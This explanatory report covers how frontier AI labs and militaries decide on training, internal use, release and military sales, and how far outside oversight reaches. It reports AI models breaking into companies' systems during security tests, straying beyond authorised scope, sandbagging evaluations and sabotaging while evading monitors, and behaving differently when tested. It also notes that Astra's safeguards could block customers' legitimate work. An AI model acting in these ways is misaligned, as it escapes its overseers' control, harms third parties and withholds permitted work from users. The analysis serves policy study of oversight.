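# Decision-making about advanced AI in corporate and military research facilities, and the limits of outside oversight

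## What is decided, where, and who can see it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The few companies that build frontier models decide what to train, what to use internally and what to sell. Armed forces decide which models go onto military networks and for what purpose. Regulators, legislators, researchers and voters mostly learn of these choices afterwards, often from documents the deciding organisation wrote itself.

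Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty researchers for outside checks on AI companies, counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The leading Chinese developers probably qualify under that definition. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimates that China is six months to a year behind (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*), though he has an interest in the race.

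### The organisations

People in the field call the companies that develop frontier models labs. The main American ones are these:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of models.
- Anthropic makes Claude; its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, makes Gemini.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now under the name SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

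DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the main developers in China.

On the military side, four Pentagon bodies matter most:

- The Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, under Michael, sets technology priorities. ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael’s 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026) lists applied AI among the six that he kept when he cut the list from fourteen.
- The Super Intelligence Office runs the department's AI and data programmes. It was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until November 2026, and its head, Cameron Stanley, reports to Michael, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.
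- The Defense Innovation Unit gives fast early contracts to commercial technology companies. Its new head, Travis Metz, answers directly to the defence secretary, a source told Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*.
- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays for early research with a high chance of failure.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory for research, and France set up a ministerial agency for defence AI in 2024. In China, the Central Military Commission directs the People's Liberation Army and its research. The European Union has no army, and its member states make their own military purchases.

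### The decisions

Five decisions matter most in the life of a frontier model: starting or continuing a large training run, using the model in-house, releasing it, selling it to a military, and disclosing an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the usual reason for caring about them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test their safeguards, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Both accept that bad choices make the risks larger, which is enough to make these decisions important.

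Training gives a model most of its abilities. In pretraining, the long first stage, a company runs an enormous volume of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of chips, without knowing exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Managers choose when the run starts, how large it is and under what conditions they would interrupt it. Outsiders seldom hear about these decisions, but on 30 November 2026 they learned that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intent. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay.

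A company can use a finished model internally long before customers have access to it. In this practice, called internal deployment, staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. The sources also described a debate over whether to keep future models in-house permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson said of that idea, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Worried insiders are not a random sample of staff, and outsiders cannot test their comparison between the unreleased models and those on sale.

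Before releasing a model, a lab runs evaluations, which are any activities that measure or describe the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. Testers commonly put questions or staged situations to the model and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Managers then compare the results with the lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards and names who decides. The lab usually publishes a system card with the model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. In established risk management, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, then judges them against the criteria. A lab that writes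 its own framework controls both the criteria and the measurements. It sometimes still decides against release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it halted GPT-6.1 Astra over its own researchers' safety concerns.

In a military sale, the lab decides whether to offer its model and on what terms, and the ministry decides whether to buy it and who may use it. Some of that use takes place on classified networks, which carry secret government information and which suppliers cannot enter without security authorisation. In October 2026 Michael ordered a study of how commercial suppliers obtain that authorisation, network access and accounts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. By November the Pentagon had models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on its networks and had excluded Anthropic.

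The fifth decision is whether and when to tell anyone after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May. The disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Why outsiders know less

Part of the gap is ordinary commercial secrecy, some of it justified. Publishing exactly how a model could help with a biological weapon, for example, would help people trying to build one. Brundage and colleagues also expect non-public information to matter more over time. Labs may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or give them only to selected customers, so testing the public product would reveal less about what exists. Systems made of several interacting models are hard to understand from their output alone,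 and more capable models may deceive their testers or do badly on purpose. Many of these authors work for organisations that assess AI models or might audit AI companies, so in arguing for deeper access they are partly promoting their own work. But their point about in-house systems fits what Mills heard from people inside the labs.

Private contracts govern most of outsiders' access. Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a lab's models or examine its practices. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had no better access than ordinary users, and developers had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the deeper assessments. Evaluators also have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got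 four. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

Terms vary from lab to lab and from country to country, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Decision | What the lab or ministry knows | What a regulator or evaluator may see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Planned dates, size, data, test results during the run, state of security | Little, unless the lab invites someone in | An announcement, if the lab makes one; for a listed company, also its statements to investors |
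| Use the model in-house | What the model can do, who uses it, what has gone wrong | Whatever a contract grants; at best, access like an employee's | Leaks to the press, and results that the lab chooses to show |
| Release the model | All test results, weak safeguards, objections from staff | The model itself for some days before release, mostly through a customer's interface | The product, the system card, some evaluators' own reports |
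| Sell it to a military | Ministry: users, purposes and results. Lab: the contract, and perhaps little of the use | Inspectors general and legislators with clearance see some of it; civilian evaluators usually see nothing of the military use | Suppliers' names, some contract values, officials' remarks |
| Disclose an incident | Logs, cause, date of discovery, known victims | Reports that a law or contract requires; a victim's own records | The lab's account, sometimes after a victim or a newspaper has spoken first |

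The second column needs a caution, because people with access to the facts may not understand them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that test results are very hard to apply to settings beyond the test. Evaluators also worry that models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Outside testers help with this. Brundage and colleagues note that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

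In defence, secrecy is required by law as well as by contract. The United States has not released the findings of its investigation into a strike in Iran in February 2026 that hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people. Hindustan Times reports that an AI targeting system was used in planning the strike. Outsiders cannot judge whether that system contributed to the mistake. Routine information is also limited. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the Pentagon's AI office was renamed, experts urged it to tell the public more about itself, as its predecessor used to do.

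### Four powers under one word

People who call for "oversight" of AI may mean the power to see, to verify, to publish or to stop. A body can hold one of these powers without the others, and there are examples of each in older industries.

In this section, to see means to have access to information that the operator keeps from the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating US nuclear power plant, where they can walk the site and read the records. The closest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside organization whose staff work inside the lab for a period with access to internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law, modeled on bank supervision, requiring every frontier company to accept one.

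Verification means establishing whether a specific claim is true. In finance, professional auditors do this work. An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It can fail badly even when the auditor has the right to see the information it needs. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion listed in its accounts as bank deposits turned out to be missing. Its auditor had approved those accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues cite the case as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

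Anthropic's training delay is public, but outsiders can't fully verify it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post also concedes that Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so it seems unlikely that the delay was invented. Outsiders still have only the company's word for its exact length and for whether the work done in the meantime was worth the wait. Anthropic can let others check such things when it wants to. In autumn 2026 it invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff about the speed of its development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified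 tasks about twice as fast as a year before, WPXI reports.

An overseer that can publish its findings can inform the public even if the subject objects. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and publishes its conclusions, but it can only make recommendations and cannot ground aircraft. Some AI evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, but they depend on the labs for future access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the labs, according to NPR.

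To stop an activity is to forbid or halt it. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. It could have refused to certify the aircraft in the first place, but it had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Brundage and colleagues take the disasters as a lesson in the danger of self-certification. A regulator that relies on the company for its facts will tend to use its power late. In AI, the power to stop a training run or an in-house use lies mostly with the lab's own management. According to Diario TI's summary, Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block releases, training runs and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk.

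Regulators of other industries mostly gained these powers after people had died. American drug makers did not need approval to sell a medicine until after one called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Brundage and colleagues recall that industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying could not grow commercially without federal safety standards. But much stricter rules followed a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

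The comparison with aircraft and medicines has limits. An aircraft design stays much the same for years, but labs change their models constantly, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Aviation also has settled tests, whereas Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

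Timing is the more serious difficulty. Approval before sale protects people from products that do harm once customers have them, but a frontier model can do harm earlier, during training or in-house use. By the time a regulator examined it for release, two of the five decisions would already have been made. Nuclear power is a better guide, since an operator needs a licence before loading the fuel. Even the aviation approach is little help for military use, because the US armed forces certify the airworthiness of their own aircraft.

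## How a lab decides to train, use and release a model

The lab that builds a frontier model has most of the power to stop it, so much depends on the lab's own rules. METR came up with the idea of a published safety framework in 2023, and twelve companies had one by the time METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the five main American labs, OpenAI explains most clearly in public who does what, so its procedure is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

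### From the first test to the signature

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy on risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High for a model that significantly increases an existing danger and Critical for one that creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

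Before a release, staff run automated tests to find out what a determined attacker could get the model to do. They test a version that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Each automated test has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The group weighs the scores with the other evidence, considers how reliable the tests are, and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs further investigation. That investigation can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

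If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards performed in tests, and how much risk remains. Staff must consider both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that does harm without anyone asking it to. They must also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level of performance it has to reach.

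The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and the framework allows the leadership to decide without the group so that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

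This arrangement has the advantage of making one person answerable for each decision. Its drawback is that the main internal check is a group of people appointed by the person they are checking. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not commit to publishing it.

### What the rules cover and where they bend

OpenAI's framework covers development and internal use as well as release, but its requirements at these earlier stages vary with the type and level of risk. A High model needs stronger security during development. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before staff use it in-house on a large scale. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written such a standard when it published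 this version of the framework in April 2025.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The company can also amend the framework through the usual procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides.

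The chain of decisions at the other labs is harder to see from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, updated in 2026) reviews the published frameworks of twelve companies line by line. The table combines its findings on the 2025 versions with OpenAI's own text. The entry on Google DeepMind's in-house use comes from the company's announcement of its September 2025 framework.

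| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can review or reverse | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board committee reviews; board can reverse | Release, some in-house use, and further development of Critical models |
| Anthropic (version of May 2025, since replaced) | Internal teams, with feedback from inside and outside | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decisions and reports | Training and release |
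| Google DeepMind | Not named | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" | Not named | Release, and large in-house deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | No clear board role | Release, and development if safeguards fail |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | No clear board role | An optional shutdown of a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

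Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, approves training and release decisions and oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from its board. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic can report a breach of their company's framework, anonymously in Anthropic's case. But they can't use this process to appeal a decision that followed the rules but that they think was wrong.

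### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model that the company rated Critical, so it tested the strictest part of the framework. The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- 7 August: In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused in-house work on the model that did not meet new security requirements.
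- 18 August: In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The largest planned run was still on hold.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarted that run.
- 1 September: In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
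- 3 September: It released Astra, with access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions restricted to a small group of testers.

OpenAI ordered the two-week pause after an incident in July, not in response to the Critical rating. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The suspicion about Astra was a further concern, and it led to the stricter controls on that model.

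The evidence for the rating looks strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested the model on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. A company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that delays its own product, although calling a model too powerful to release freely can also help advertise it.

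The case for the safeguards is harder to judge. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach systems outside its task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, and OpenAI also added classifiers that look for misuse and monitors that can stop the model mid-task. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work such as writing a demonstration attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

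But in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when the model was told to hide. The finding can't change Astra's cybersecurity rating, which is already the highest. It matters more for biology and AI research, where a model could stay below a threshold by hiding its ability.

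It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so. Meanwhile, some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI can argue that it had not yet confirmed its suspicion, that the framework requires only extra safeguards when a model is forecast to reach Critical, and that it had defined those safeguards by 1 September. That reading is defensible, but under it the halt rule did not stop all work on the model it was written for. OpenAI's announcements describe the new controls in some detail but don't set out a Critical standard that anyone could check them against.

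OpenAI also did not name the person who decided in any of the four announcements. Under the framework, it was Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designated. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained the Critical rating to reporters, according to Axios, but that does not show that she made the decision. OpenAI did not disclose in these posts what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether any member disagreed, or whether the board's committee reviewed the release. It also gave test results without pass marks, so readers cannot tell whether Astra met the target by refusing 91.5% of the trick requests. OpenAI also controls the longer record in its system cards. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, that it has the final say on what goes into them.

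On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The scores and the name of whoever made the decision do not seem to be public. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed staying within authorised scope as one of Astra's improvements, so apparently such an improvement does not automatically carry over to the next version. The case also exposes a gap in the framework, which has thresholds for what a model is able to do but only safeguard requirements for what it tends to do, which was the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

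### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the firmest commitment in the industry. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Without those safeguards, it would pause training more capable models, whatever its competitors were doing.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

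Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The argument has some force, because a pause by one lab does not remove the danger from the others' models, and keeping the old promise might have lost Anthropic its position without making anyone safer. In the 2026 update of their study, Stelling and colleagues also credit the company with publishing its reasons at length, which other labs have not always done when they weakened a commitment.

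Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can fall across an industry when companies measure their risk against their competitors'. OpenAI's exception for competition and Meta's rule, which applies only to models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, both carry this danger. If the leading labs are close together, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to stop. A company following such a rule also has to estimate its own lead when it has a strong interest in the answer.

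OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November. The headline of the publication Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), was therefore too pessimistic, at least for the rest of that year. But both companies chose to stop and set their own terms for starting again, and neither would have broken a promise to pause unilaterally if it had continued.

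### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a lab should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where accidents can be fatal. British offshore oil operators, for example, have had to submit safety cases to a regulator since the 1990s, a requirement introduced after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform.

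A safety case differs from an ordinary test report mainly in what its writer has to prove. A tester who finds no problem has shown only that the tests found none. The writer of a safety case has to state a claim, give reasons for believing it, and support each reason with evidence, so that a critic can look for the weak step.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three usual arguments a developer can make about a frontier model: it is unable to cause a given harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, or the model is unlikely to try. These options narrow as models improve, as they have with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. An argument from safeguards would have to account for the finding that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors. An argument from Astra's good behaviour would depend on tests, and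 a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

A safety case is harder to make for a training run. The usual case covers a finished system in a known setting, but a model in training keeps changing, and the lab trains it further to give it abilities it does not have yet. A case written at the start could be out of date halfway through, so the lab would need to decide in advance when to pause training and argue the case again, perhaps after a fixed amount of computing or when a test result jumps.

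OpenAI already did something similar in August 2026, when it held back its largest run and restarted it once new requirements for security and for evidence of alignment were in place. The monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI did not publish the argument that these measures were enough. A safety-case rule would require someone to write that argument down, but its value would depend on who has to accept it. A regulator does this for an oil platform. If a lab's chief executive accepts his own company's case, the rule mainly improves the lab's documentation.

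### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to measure what the frameworks commit companies to. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

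Anthropic came first with only 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall can't be blamed on a lack of known methods. The scores for independent checks on management vary widely:

| Company | Overall | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
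| OpenAI | 33% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored high for external audit, but it committed only to a review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

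The scores measure documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents suggest. OpenAI lost marks because it had not committed to telling anyone when a model reached Critical, but in August 2026 it announced within a day that it suspected one had. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where it would normally have reported them. Rankings also depend on what is measured. AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta comes out slightly ahead here. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. They disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's ranking with some care.

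The frameworks have also changed. The published scores reflect xAI's August 2025 revision, which replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. Google DeepMind also revised its framework during the study. Anthropic's score is for the version it replaced in February 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It covers models in external use, but internal ones only "in some cases". OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation but has since announced that it will revise it. The two highest scores are therefore for an Anthropic framework that is no longer in force and an OpenAI framework that the company considers out of date.

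### What an internal audit would add

Internal audit is the check that labs most obviously lack. Listed companies, banks and public bodies usually have a team that checks whether the organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a lab could set up such a team, which could review the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions.

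Decision procedures are the easiest of these to audit, and auditing them is the least disruptive, because they change slowly and auditors need little specialist knowledge of AI. At OpenAI, auditors could have checked whether the Safety Advisory Group received all the unfavourable results on Astra, whether anyone set the pass marks before seeing the scores, and whether the work that management paused in August had stopped. The Safety Advisory Group isn't well placed to check these things, since it is part of the procedure and answers to the chief executive. An audit team would answer to the board, which could then compare management's account with the auditors'.

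Auditing the models would give more direct evidence about danger, but Gomez and colleagues expect it to cost more, delay releases and go out of date quickly. By their figures, labs release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after roughly three releases. They consider more frequent or continuous audits, and a mixed team with a permanent head inside the company and outside specialists for particular jobs. Staff auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but they are less independent than outsiders, especially in a company dominated by its founder.

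The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does this work. An internal auditor would still have no power to stop a release, and its reports would normally stay inside the company.

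## Who can overrule a lab's management

An internal auditor reports to the board, which is the first body that can overrule a chief executive. In an American company, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Anyone who chooses the directors therefore has indirect power over management, and who holds that power varies widely among the five main American labs.

| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Whose interests the directors must serve | Who can remove the chief executive |
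|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | On safety and security, only the mission; otherwise a balance of shareholders, affected people and the mission | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' votes normally decide the other three | A balance of shareholders, affected people and the company's public purpose | The board; the Trust can replace four of its members |
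| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, whose two founders have roughly half the votes | Alphabet and its shareholders | Alphabet's management can replace DeepMind's head; Alphabet's board can replace Alphabet's chief executive |
| Meta | Shareholders, with most votes held by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive | Meta and its shareholders | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace the board |
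| xAI | Shareholders of SpaceX, its parent, with most votes held by Elon Musk, the chief executive | SpaceX and its shareholders | The board on paper, but Musk can replace the board |

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This status lets directors accept a loss for the sake of safety but rarely obliges them to. Delaware courts accept the balance that informed, disinterested directors choose unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders, not the public the company is supposed to benefit, can sue to enforce the balance. At a large listed company, those suing must together own at least $2 million in shares.

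### OpenAI dismisses Altman and takes him back

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder could outvote them, but Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of those employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

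The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman was a poor test of a dispute about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave the staff almost no reasons. A board that could point to a documented danger might have kept more people on its side. But the directors had all the formal power they needed and still lost, because the staff could leave and Microsoft, a rich partner, was ready to hire them.

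### The attorneys general set conditions

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Its first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI could not proceed comfortably if those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, or California, where it operates, objected. A group of nonprofits and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its mission.

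The two states agreed not to object in October 2025, after OpenAI had made twenty concessions. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms, among others:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
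- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can order measures up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
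- The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, called the result a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

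Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, can't cite what a delay will cost shareholders when they decide safety questions. But it isn't hard to present a commercial argument as an argument about OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A director could claim that OpenAI needs the revenue from a release to stay ahead of a less careful rival, and it would be difficult to prove that she really had shareholders in mind.

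The limits of the committee's power are also unclear. The agreement gives it oversight of both development and deployment, but the strongest measure listed is halting a release. The agreement doesn't specify whether the committee can stop a training run or in-house use. The committee is supposed to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, consistent with practice before the restructuring. The details are in a contract that goes to the attorney general but isn't public.

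Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California showed in 2026 that it was willing to sue OpenAI. But the 21 days' notice does not give the attorney general a veto, and the attorney general's office has to spot a breach before a court can consider it. The office meets senior OpenAI staff at least quarterly and relies heavily on information from the company.

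### What reviewers could check after a year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) went through the twenty concessions one by one. Its lawyers, from the nonprofits Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, are critics of OpenAI and not neutral judges, but they separate what they know from what they assume. Their findings add up as follows:

| Finding | Concessions | Examples |
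|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation appoints the directors; committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Committee's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
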